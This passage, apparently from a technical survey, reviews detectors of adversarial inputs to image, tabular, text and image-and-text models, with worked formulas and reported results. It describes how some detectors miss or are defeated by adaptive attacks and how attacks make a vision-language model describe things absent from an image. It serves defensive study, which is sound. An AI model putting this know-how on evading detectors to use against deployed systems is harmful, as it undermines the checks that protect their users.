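The neighbours' labels often gave the correct class after a Carlini-Wagner attack, but seldom did after the basic iterative method. Papernot and McDaniel ran Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, the lowest confidence setting. Most of an attacked image's neighbours in the early layers still had the original label. A higher κ, which made LID miss far more attacked images, could weaken this method too.

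An attacked image with the wrong final label can still have low credibility, but the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Most attacked traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, while the network's confidence in the wrong label was often above 0.9 for FGSM and the basic iterative method. But flagging every input with a credibility below 0.5 could flag as many as half of all normal inputs. Papernot and McDaniel plotted how credibility relates to accuracy but did not report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

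Unusual inputs that were not adversarial also had low credibility. Average credibility was 6% when Papernot and McDaniel gave the MNIST network pictures of letters, and 9% when they gave it digits rotated by 45 degrees.

The neighbours can help an analyst judge an alarm. A standard ImageNet network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball". The most similar basketball pictures in the training data showed players with a similarly coloured ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the closest training pictures showed tennis players on grass. An analyst who saw those pictures could guess that the error was not caused by an attack.

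An attacker who targets the method can defeat it, as *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) showed with small changes to MNIST digits.

### Influential training examples

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) compares two rankings of the training examples, one by how close they are to the input in feature space and the other by how much they contributed to the model's prediction. For a normal photograph of a truck, the training images of trucks that contributed most to the prediction should also be among the photograph's nearest neighbours. Cohen and colleagues expected this not to hold for adversarial inputs.

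They measured contribution with an influence function, which estimates how the model's error on an input *x* would change if a training example *z* had counted slightly more in training:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves. Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is −2 for the input *x* and −1 for the training example *z*, and H is 4. The influence is −(−2) × (1/4) × (−1) = −0.5. Extra weight on *z* would lower the error on *x*, so *z* is a helpful example. If the gradient for *z* were +1, the influence would be +0.5 and *z* would be harmful.

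For each input, the detector selects the most helpful and most harmful training examples, between 10 and 500 of each. It records each example's distance from the input in feature space and its rank among the input's nearest neighbours. The rankings by helpfulness and by distance agree if the most helpful example is, say, the third nearest of 49,000, but not if it is the 6,000th. A logistic regression trained on normal and attacked images turns these measurements into a score.

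Cohen and colleagues also turned Deep k-Nearest Neighbors into a detector by training a logistic regression on its p-values. They used neighbours from only the last hidden layer because using all layers gave very poor results. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes. The elastic-net attack is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that favours changing fewer pixels.

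| Fixed attack | CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN | CIFAR-10, influence | CIFAR-100, Deep k-NN | CIFAR-100, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.878 | >0.999 | 0.937 | >0.999 |
| Saliency-map attack | 0.954 | 0.995 | 0.835 | 0.975 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.969 | 0.995 | 0.938 | 0.965 |
| PGD | 0.868 | 0.983 | 0.738 | 0.966 |
| Elastic-net attack | 0.852 | 0.951 | 0.784 | 0.749 |

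The influence detector did better in every row but one. Both detectors were weaker against DeepFool and the elastic-net attack on CIFAR-100. Its 100 classes each have fewer training pictures, so a normal picture probably has more neighbours from other classes, and an attacked one stands out less.

In a further test, the detector worked almost as well without the neighbour ranks, which measure the mismatch between the lists most directly. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the full detector had an AUC of 0.9982 when it used only the last hidden layer. With only the distances to the helpful examples, the AUC was 0.9979. This casts doubt on the idea that the mismatch is what reveals the attack. In that test the detector was in effect another distance score, although it measured distance to a more relevant set of examples than the whole predicted class.

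Finding those examples is slow because the defender has to compute the influence of every training example on every new input. To finish their experiments, Cohen and colleagues computed it for a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training examples when testing, and they say the method needs to become much faster before anyone can deploy it.

They also tried an attack that took account of the detector, and the detector's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 90.8%. This is weak evidence of security because the attack kept the altered image close to the examples that were helpful for the original image, whereas the detector measures the distance to those that are helpful for the altered one.

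### Neighbourhood graphs

In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise the neighbourhoods of attacked images. Their reference set contains normal images and an adversarial copy of each. The detector retrieves the five reference images nearest to a new input in the last hidden layer, then the five nearest to each of those, up to 30 in all. The input and these images become the nodes of a graph, and each node stores its image's activations.

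The detector links the input to every other node. Whether it links two neighbours *i* and *j* depends on the distance d(i, j) between them:

A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t · d(i, j) + θ))

Training sets the constants *t* and θ, and the detector links two images if A is above a threshold. With t = −2 and θ = −4, A is 0.88 for two images at distance 1 and 0.12 for two at distance 3, so a threshold of 0.5 links only the closer pair. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight each node should give to the nodes it is linked to, then classifies the whole graph as normal or adversarial. The detector does not use the neighbours' class labels, so the network has to learn what the neighbourhood of an adversarial input looks like without a count of the labels that disagree with the prediction.

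When Abusnaina and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.840 for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to above 0.999 for an attack that needs only the model's outputs. When they trained it on Carlini-Wagner alone, its AUC was 0.985 against FGSM, but only 0.631 against PGD and 0.585 against AutoAttack. With the same training on ImageNet, its AUC against PGD was 0.896. In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) criticise the method for depending on examples of known attacks.

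Removing the links from the graph lowered the AUC from 0.914 to 0.872 against PGD on CIFAR-10 and from 0.861 to 0.774 against Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, but made a difference of only about two percentage points or less for the other fixed attacks in that comparison. The adversarial copies in the reference set sometimes helped more than the links. In a simpler version of the graph, they raised the AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.543 to 0.858. Checking one image took about 1.5 seconds.

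### Conflicting results for the same detector

Abusnaina and colleagues also tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on CIFAR-10 and got much lower AUCs than Cohen and colleagues. The AUC against Carlini-Wagner was 0.615, compared with 0.969 in Cohen and colleagues' results. Against PGD it was 0.512, about as good as guessing, compared with 0.868.

The choice of layers may account for part of the gap. Abusnaina and colleagues took neighbours from many layers, which had also worked badly for Cohen and colleagues. This counts against the original explanation of the method, that the early layers contain the evidence of the attack. In Papernot and McDaniel's own measurements, the neighbours in early layers have many different labels even for normal images, so a few more with labels that differ from the prediction may be hard to notice. But the choice of layers cannot explain the whole gap, because a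 simpler neighbour check that Abusnaina and colleagues ran on the last layer alone had an AUC of only 0.653 against Carlini-Wagner.

The attacks also differed in strength. Abusnaina and colleagues chose the smallest perturbation budget that fooled the model more than half the time, and they do not say whether they removed the failed attempts. If those stayed in the test, many "adversarial" images were classified correctly and had neighbours whose labels matched the prediction, so comparing labels could not have flagged them. The two teams also used different networks. As with LID, a defender would have to measure the AUC on their own model.

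That measurement depends on the model's feature space, so when the model is replaced, the defender must recompute the stored activations and recalibrate or retrain the detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapted a detector from one network to another instead of training a new one. Adapting gave a higher AUC overall, though a new detector remained competitive with very little training data.

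### Neighbours in two spaces

Some newer detectors check whether two similarity measures disagree. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) represents each class by the average feature vector of its training images, then finds the class closest to the input twice, using a different measure each time. One measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up differences across all the features. The other counts the features that differ by more than a set fraction of the average difference. If the two measures pick different classes, the detector flags the input.

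The reasoning is that an attacker who can make only a limited change can spread it over many features or concentrate it in a few, and will struggle to fool both measures at once. Li and Shoukry prove that an attack cannot fool both if, among other conditions, it changes no feature by more than 3/16 of its value, the two measures agree on the unaltered image, and the average vectors of the two classes are far enough apart.

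The measures sometimes disagree on normal images, and each such image causes a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 97% of attacks with a precision of 0.96. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with more classes, it caught 94% with a precision of 0.71. If half the test images were adversarial, the false-positive rates were about 4% and 38%.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar et al., 2026) compares an input's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours after rounding every pixel to a prime number. A brightness of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit decides whether the result is 0.37 or 0.41. An attack moves the image a long way in feature space but only slightly in the rounded space. The detector takes six measurements of how far the neighbours' distances and labels differ between the two spaces and passes them to a trained classifier.

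The primes may matter less than the comparison with neighbours. At the four-digit precision that Kaul and colleagues use in their examples, consecutive primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding changes a pixel by at most 0.0036, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Neighbours in the rounded space should therefore be almost the same as neighbours by raw pixel values, which a defender could find without primes or secret bits.

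He et al. make 50 altered copies of the input, for instance by rotating it or shifting its colours, and use these as its neighbours instead of stored examples. A second model then labels the copies. The detector flags the input if too few of these labels match the protected model's prediction, or if the copies lie too far from the input in the second model's feature space. Disagreement between the models is only informative if the second model is accurate. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 81% for the protected model.

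### Neighbours in tables

A table of loan applications mixes amounts of money, ages and categories, so there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two rows. Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data*, define neighbours by matching values instead. Their detector needs only the model's inputs and predictions, and a reference set of labelled rows collected when the model was not under attack.

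Wawrowski and colleagues first build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original one. It consists of 2,500 approximation reducts, small sets of columns that each predict the decision almost as well as all the columns together. For example, if income and credit score are nearly enough to predict whether the model approves a loan, those two columns form a reduct. The researchers accept a surrogate only if its agreement with the original model scores above 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

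Two rows are neighbours if they have the same values in all the columns of at least one reduct. Suppose a row has the values (A, B, C) and every pair of columns is a reduct. Then (A, B, D) is a neighbour because it matches in the first two columns, but (A, D, D) is not because it matches only in the first. The median neighbourhood contained 3.4% of the reference rows. When Wawrowski and colleagues defined neighbours with a random forest instead, the median was 72%, and neighbourhoods that broad could not reveal a small change.

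They compute eight diagnostic attributes from each neighbourhood. They call a true label a "target" and a prediction by the surrogate an "approximation".

| Attribute | What it measures | Needs true labels for the new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood size | Share of reference rows that are neighbours | No |
| Uncertainty | How evenly the surrogate spreads its probability over the classes | No |
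| Prediction consistency with targets | Share of neighbours whose true label equals the model's prediction | No |
| Targets and approximations inconsistency | How little probability the surrogate gives to the neighbours' true labels | No |
| Approximations diversity | How mixed the surrogate's predictions for the neighbours are | No |
| Targets diversity | How mixed the neighbours' true labels are, relative to the data under test | Yes, for the data as a whole |
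| Target consistency with targets | Share of neighbours with the same true label as the row | Yes |
| Target consistency with approximations | Share of neighbours for which the surrogate predicts the row's true label | Yes |

Prediction consistency is the measure most similar to the count in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. Wawrowski and colleagues use it in a rule that labels an input an attack if uncertainty is below 0.23 and prediction consistency is below 0.35.

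Suppose the model rejects an altered loan application, but only two of its ten neighbours are rejected applications. Prediction consistency is then 0.2. If the surrogate gives 97% to one answer and 3% to the other, the uncertainty is 0.19 and the rule raises an alarm. At 90% and 10%, the uncertainty would be 0.47 and the rule would not raise one. With two classes, an alarm requires the surrogate to give one answer a probability of more than about 96%. The rule therefore flags inputs when the prediction looks certain but most similar rows have a different label. Wawrowski and colleagues write that natural errors rarely meet both conditions, but report no true-positive or false-positive rate for the rule.

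### What the tabular results depend on

Wawrowski and colleagues tested 22 data sets, seven attacks and four kinds of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained two detectors on the diagnostic attributes, one with XGBoost and one with a random forest. Both reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of clean data passed) of at least 0.94.

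These figures are for a detector that receives attributes aggregated over a whole set of rows and decides whether the set, rather than any single input, is under attack. In the experiments, the attacker had altered every row in the set, and the attacked model's balanced accuracy typically fell by about 0.7. A live system would more likely receive a few adversarial rows among many normal ones. If prediction consistency averages 0.9 for normal rows and 0.2 for attacked ones, a set with 1% attacked rows averages 0.893, which is hard to tell from normal variation.

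The mix of clean and attacked sets also inflates some of the results. If each combination of data set and model supplied one clean set and seven attacked ones, 616 of the 704 sets were attacked. A detector that always raised an alarm would then have a precision of 0.875, so the reported precision of 0.97 or more is less impressive than it looks. Balanced accuracy is the better guide because the same detector would score only 0.5 on it.

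The most important input to both detectors was the attacked model's balanced accuracy on the set. Computing it requires the true labels, which the defender of a live system usually lacks. With those labels, the defender could see the drop in accuracy directly and would have little need for a detector. Wawrowski and colleagues recognised part of this problem and retrained the detectors without this input. The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy with and without that feature, for each choice of held-out test data.

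| Held out for testing | XGBoost, with model accuracy | XGBoost, without | Random forest, with model accuracy | Random forest, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the sets | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| One data set | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| One kind of model | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| One attack | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The loss was small when the detector had seen the same data sets and models in training. It was larger on a new data set, which is what anyone installing a ready-made detector would have. There the random forest still caught 97% of attacked sets, but its balanced accuracy of 0.86 implies that it also flagged about 25% of clean ones. With the model's accuracy as a feature, it flagged about 8% of clean sets.

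The seemingly reassuring results for a new attack give no information about false alarms. Precision was exactly 1.00 in every trial, and balanced accuracy equalled the detection rate, as would happen if the test data contained only attacked sets.

Detection still required true labels after the model's accuracy was removed, because both target consistency attributes remained. One of these, target consistency with approximations, had ranked just behind model accuracy in importance for both detectors. Wawrowski and colleagues did not test a detector that used only what a live system can observe.

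An earlier study offers indirect evidence that such a detector could work. *Towards automated detection of adversarial attacks on tabular data* (Biczyk and Wawrowski, 2023) compared the distribution of each attribute before and after three attacks on the same 22 data sets. The difference was statistically significant in 95% of comparisons for uncertainty and in 81% for prediction consistency, neither of which needs new labels. But these data sets were also fully attacked. A significant difference also doesn't establish that detection would be reliable, because ordinary changes in the data, such as a new group of customers, could shift the same attributes.

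One of the seven attacks in the later study was random noise, which Ma and colleagues had counted as normal when they tested LID. The tabular detector's score counts both flagged noise and flagged deliberate changes as successes, so it does not show that the detector can tell an attacker from a faulty sensor or a data entry error.

Identifying the type of attack was much harder than detecting it. Balanced accuracy across eight classes was between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.125 for random guessing. Some of the confusion is understandable because PGD and the basic iterative method, one of the most commonly confused pairs, are nearly the same attack. Wawrowski and colleagues report that these results got noticeably worse without model accuracy as a feature, but the figures in their tables are identical with and without it.

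Another test used FGSM at 20 strengths from 0 to 0.2. Without model accuracy, detection had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 with the random forest and 0.90 with XGBoost. These figures cover the whole range and do not separately measure detection of the smallest changes.

All seven were fixed attacks. Wawrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attacker, which they say might choose changes that alter the model's answer while keeping the row consistent with its neighbours.

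## Do the model's own predictions give an attack away?

Looking for evidence of an attack in the model's response to an input takes less computation than searching through stored examples. The simplest signals come from a single prediction. Others require the defender to run the model several times or inspect its internal activations.

### Confidence and energy

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. It converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

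pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Top-class confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The energy score uses the logits directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) gives it as

E(x) = T · ln Σ exp(zᵢ / T)

where T is a constant, set to 1 in the example below. A low value of either score suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Some papers, including *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), reverse the sign, so that unfamiliar inputs have high energy.

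Suppose a picture of a truck has logits of 8 for "truck", 2 for "ship" and 1 for "cat". The confidence is 99.7% and the energy is 8.0. Both scores are lower for an unfamiliar object with logits of 2, 1 and 1, which has a confidence of 58% and an energy of 2.6. But the two scores don't always fall together. Subtracting 6 from each of the truck's logits would lower the energy to 2.0 and leave the confidence at 99.7%.

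Suppose an attacker alters the picture of the truck so that its logits are 3 for "truck", 9 for "ship" and 1 for "cat". The confidence is again 99.7% and the energy is 9.0. By both scores, the altered picture looks at least as normal as the original, because neither score depends on whether the predicted class is correct. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), both scores may miss adversarial inputs that receive confident wrong predictions.

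Many attacks produce confident wrong predictions. PGD keeps raising the model's error for a fixed number of steps, even after the prediction changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports the effect on 14 image classifiers. With budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 per pixel, the AUC for detecting attacks by low confidence was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023. At the largest budget, the model was less confident on a random normal image than on a random attacked one about 98% of the time.

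A defender could reverse the rule and flag unusually high confidence, but would then miss attacks that lower it. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured an average confidence of 92% on normal CIFAR-10 images. It was 98% after a Carlini-Wagner attack and 95% after the basic iterative method, but 73% after DeepFool and 43% after one version of the saliency-map attack.

### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

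*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested confidence and energy on a more extreme case. Borji made large changes to images that kept the model's answer the same, rather than small changes that alter it. The method used gradients to keep the error low while holding each image at least a set distance from the original. The model's label is still correct, but the model should not be certain about a picture that nobody can recognise.

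On CIFAR-10, the network kept the original label for every image, with nearly 100% confidence. In a pilot study, five participants recognised 8% of the most heavily altered images, compared with 85% of the unaltered ones.

Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of normal images. Detectors based on confidence and energy caught none of the altered images, while one based on Mahalanobis distance in feature space caught all of them, even at the smallest change tested. On ordinary PGD images, the confidence detector again caught none, and the Mahalanobis detector caught 98%.

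A nearest-neighbour detector that used cosine similarity also caught none of the heavily altered images. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of activations and doesn't depend on their magnitude, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have the highest possible similarity even though they are far apart. Borji found that the altered images kept a high cosine similarity to training images, so searching feature space can't reveal an attack if the similarity measure leaves out what the attack changed.

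The Mahalanobis result also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the detector caught between 1% and 50% of the altered images, depending on the size of the change. The images used to set the threshold mattered too. Borji fitted a version with a separate covariance for each class and set its threshold on the same images, and it then flagged 77% of new normal images.

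### Disagreement across dropout runs

A single prediction may be confident but fragile. Feinman and colleagues tested for fragility with dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. They left dropout on after training and ran the same input through the network many times, so that each run used a slightly different network. If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities in run *r*, and there are *L* runs, the disagreement is

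U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ F_r(x)‖²

The disagreement is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. Suppose there are two classes and four runs. If the runs give "ship" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90, the disagreement is 0.0025. If they give 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, it is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.02, only the second input raises an alarm. Real tests used about 30 runs, so each check takes about 30 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

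On MNIST, that threshold caught 96% of images altered with FGSM or the saliency-map attack and flagged fewer than 1% of normal images. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure has no accompanying false-positive rate, so it is hard to compare with other detectors' results.

This signal may work well against Carlini-Wagner because the attack tends to leave images close to the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different network can easily predict a different class. An attack that pushes images further across the boundary may cause less disagreement between the networks.

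### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues changed the input instead of the network. They removed detail that people hardly need, a step they call squeezing, and checked whether the prediction changed. They used three kinds of squeezer:

- Reducing the colour depth leaves fewer possible brightness levels. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so an attacker who raises a pixel's brightness from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect on the squeezed picture.
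- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as two pixels by two.
- Non-local smoothing replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from a larger area of the picture.

For each squeezed copy, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new class probabilities. The detector uses the highest score from any squeezer:

s(x) = max over squeezers of ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

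Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities. Suppose the model gives an altered panda probabilities of 0.95 for "gibbon", 0.02 for "panda" and 0.03 for everything else. After smoothing, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.80 and 0.08. The score for this squeezer is 0.83 + 0.78 + 0.05 = 1.66, close to the maximum of 2. If the other squeezers give 0.40 and 0.90, the final score is 1.66, the largest of the three.

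Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of normal images in a training sample exceeded it. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. A score of 1.14 means that squeezing has moved 57% of the probability to other classes. The thresholds for photographs had to be high because squeezing also disrupts the model's predictions on normal photographs. Smoothing alone cut its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

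The table shows the share of successful fixed attacks that the detector caught. Each figure for a single attack is based on roughly 50 images or fewer.

| Fixed attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| Basic iterative method | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | Excluded | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner, small L2 distance | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels changed | 91% | 98% | 98% |
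| All attacks tested | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| False-positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

The squeezers complement each other. On CIFAR-10, smoothing caught 98% of the Carlini-Wagner images with few changed pixels, while reducing the colour depth to five bits caught only 10%, because those pixels had changed too much for rounding to undo.

On photographs, FGSM was again the hardest attack to detect, followed by the basic iterative method. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes than squeezing can undo, but their measurements don't support this for the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10, by both L-infinity and L2 distance, it made smaller changes than a version of Carlini-Wagner that the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

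In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) found a more serious failure when they tested feature squeezing against PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Its AUC was 0.25 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.13 at 32/255, because squeezing usually changed the predictions less for attacked images than for normal ones.

### Noise and attribution

PASA, the detector that Bhusal and colleagues designed, can use either unusual instability or unusual stability as a warning sign. It adds random noise to an input *x* to make a noisy copy *x′*, then measures two changes:

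δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁

δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁

Z is the list of logits. If the logits go from (8, 2, 1) to (6, 3, 1), δ₁ is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. IG stands for integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. It moves in a straight line from a baseline *u*, such as a black image, to the input, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(u + α(x − u)) dα

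For a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution is its difference from the baseline times its weight. A pixel with brightness 0.6 and weight 0.05 contributes 0.03 relative to black.

Adding noise changed the logits of normal images less than those of attacked images on MNIST, but more on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that normal photographs lie near class boundaries, where noise easily changes their logits, while attacked ones lie farther from the boundaries, in regions with little training data.

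The consistency score in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* gave the opposite result. It treats unstable predictions as suspicious, and its AUC against PGD was 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The size of the disturbance may explain part of the conflict. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of PASA's noise was 15% of the image's brightness range, almost five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Noise that strong can change predictions on normal inputs too. The fall in AUC at larger budgets also suggests that predictions become more stable as an attack pushes inputs further past the decision boundary.

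Bhusal and colleagues set PASA's thresholds using only normal images, but they chose the noise level that gave the best detection of adversarial images, so the design still depended on known attacks. The table shows the share of attacked images caught at thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. VGG and ResNet are two network designs.

| Fixed attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
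|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 97.0% | 23.3% | 22.9% |
| Basic iterative method, 8/255 | 8.2% | 37.1% | 10.9% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 100% | 55.0% | 25.2% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 100% | 77.1% | 95.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.4% | 20.2% | 97.8% |

PASA caught nearly all the Carlini-Wagner images on one CIFAR-10 network and a fifth of them on the other. On ImageNet, it caught 99% of PGD images at 8/255 with both networks tested, but only 15% to 30% of FGSM images. Bhusal and colleagues' average AUCs include attacks with budgets up to 64/255, which are easier to detect on photographs, so the averages overstate how well PASA detects small changes.

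The paper also describes the alarm rule inconsistently. In one place, either measure can raise an alarm on its own, and in another, both must cross their thresholds. If each measure alone flagged 5% of normal images, the first rule would flag between 5% and 10% of them, and the second at most 5%.

### Altered text

An attacker can't change a word by 8/255, so attacks on text swap words, misspell them or add new ones. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds the result. The language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and for *n* words the perplexity is

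PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words))

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their perplexity is 4.5. If an attacker replaces the third word with one whose probability is 0.001 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 14.1.

A perplexity detector is therefore suited to random strings, heavy misspelling and ungrammatical text. It would probably flag the unreadable hub documents that Pathak and Sharma built from word fragments. It is unlikely to catch a fluent false statement or a natural paraphrase. It can also miss a small edit in a long document because the score is an average. In a 200-word text, the same replacement raises the perplexity by only about 2%. Unusual names, program code and ordinary typing errors may cause false alarms.

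Word frequency is another signal. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attacks which swap words for synonyms tend to choose rarer ones. In IMDb film reviews, the words that one attack replaced had typically appeared about 665 times in the training text, and their substitutes about 40 times.

Their detector, FGWS, reverses such swaps. It replaces each word below a frequency threshold with the most common word of similar meaning, if that word is more common than the original. It then runs the classifier again and flags the input if the probability of the original prediction has fallen by more than a second threshold, γ.

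In one example, a model rated a description of a "smart", "sweet" romantic comedy as positive with 99.9% probability. An attack changed the two words to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and the model then rated the sentence negative with 56.3% probability. FGWS changed both words back, which reduced the probability of "negative" to 0.1%. The score was the drop in that probability, 0.562.

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of normal texts in a validation set. On new texts, it flagged 9.3% of IMDb reviews and 11.4% of the sentences in SST-2, a set of shorter film comments. Against four fixed attacks on the language model RoBERTa, it caught 76% to 92% of successful attacks on IMDb and 57% to 75% on SST-2. The rates may be lower on SST-2 because shorter texts contain fewer altered words to detect.

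FGWS and perplexity miss different edits. A rare synonym in a long review may hardly affect the perplexity, but FGWS can detect it if the prediction depends on it. FGWS works only on whole-word swaps, so it isn't designed to detect misspellings, and it can't detect a paraphrase made of common words. Mozes and colleagues leave open whether it would detect swaps between equally common words. In preliminary tests, attacks restricted to such swaps were much less successful because they had fewer words to choose from.

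### Features inside image-and-text models

Models that answer questions about images often produce free text, so there may be no short list of class probabilities to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that uses the model's inner activations instead. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a list of activations from a few features chosen from a much larger set, in this case 64 at a time out of 32,768.

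The researchers compared feature activity in 800 normal images and 100 attacked ones, and selected the 256 features whose activity was most typical of attacks. The model divides each image into small units called tokens. The score is the average number of selected features that are active per token:

N(x) = (1/|T|) · Σ over tokens t · Σ over selected features i · 1[aᵢ,ₜ > 0]

Here |T| is the number of image tokens, aᵢ,ₜ is the activation of feature *i* at token *t*, and the bracket equals 1 if the feature is active. If an image has three tokens, with 12, 9 and 15 selected features active on them, its score is 12. The threshold is set so that only 2% of a separate set of normal images score above it. That set had just 100 images, so the two highest scores largely determine the threshold.

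The researchers tested SAEgis on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small, openly available model, with three fixed attacks designed to make a model describe something the image doesn't show. When the features came from the same kind of images and the same attack as the test, a version that averaged scores from three layers caught 91% to 100% of attacked images.

A detector that uses a single layer can miss new attacks. With features chosen from an older attack, a detector on the layer that passes image information to the language model caught only 28% to 58% of images from two newer attacks. A detector on the first layer of the image encoder, which mostly responds to textures and edges, caught 83% to 98%. Averaging the three layers raised this to 90% to 99%.

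New kinds of images mainly affected the false alarm rate. In one test, the researchers chose the features and threshold using medical images, then ran the three-layer detector on everyday photographs. It caught all 100 attacked photographs, but its precision of 81.9% implies that it also flagged about 22 of the 100 normal ones, eleven times the intended rate.

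## Does looking at many inputs together reveal more than looking at one?

Looking at inputs together can reveal patterns that a detector misses when it scores each one separately. A change too small to notice in one picture may stand out when fifty pictures share it, and a picture that looks normal may be the 300th nearly identical one a system has received that day. Researchers have therefore built batch tests, which compare a set of inputs with normal data, and stateful detectors, which store earlier queries and check whether new ones resemble them.

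### Maximum mean discrepancy

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a set of suspect inputs comes from the same distribution as normal data. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar inputs are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD² = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

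The similarity of two inputs is 1 if they are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, along the same kind of curve as in the kernel density score. If both sets come from the same source, inputs in A resemble those in B about as much as inputs within each set resemble one another, so the result is close to 0.

The result also varies by chance, so the defender has to find out how large it can get when there is no real difference. A permutation test does this by shuffling:

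1. Compute the MMD between the normal set and the suspect set.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, deal them into two new sets, and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least the original MMD.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05.

Suppose each set has four pictures and all four suspects are adversarial. Two different pictures of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and a normal and an adversarial picture have a similarity of 0.3. The original MMD², leaving out comparisons of a picture with itself, is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. There are 70 ways to assign the eight pictures to two sets of four. Two of them separate the kinds completely and give 1.0. Another 32 put three of one kind and one of the other in each set, which gives 0.125, and the remaining 36 mix the kinds evenly, which gives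 −0.17. Only two of the 70 assignments give a value as high as the original, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and the test raises an alarm.

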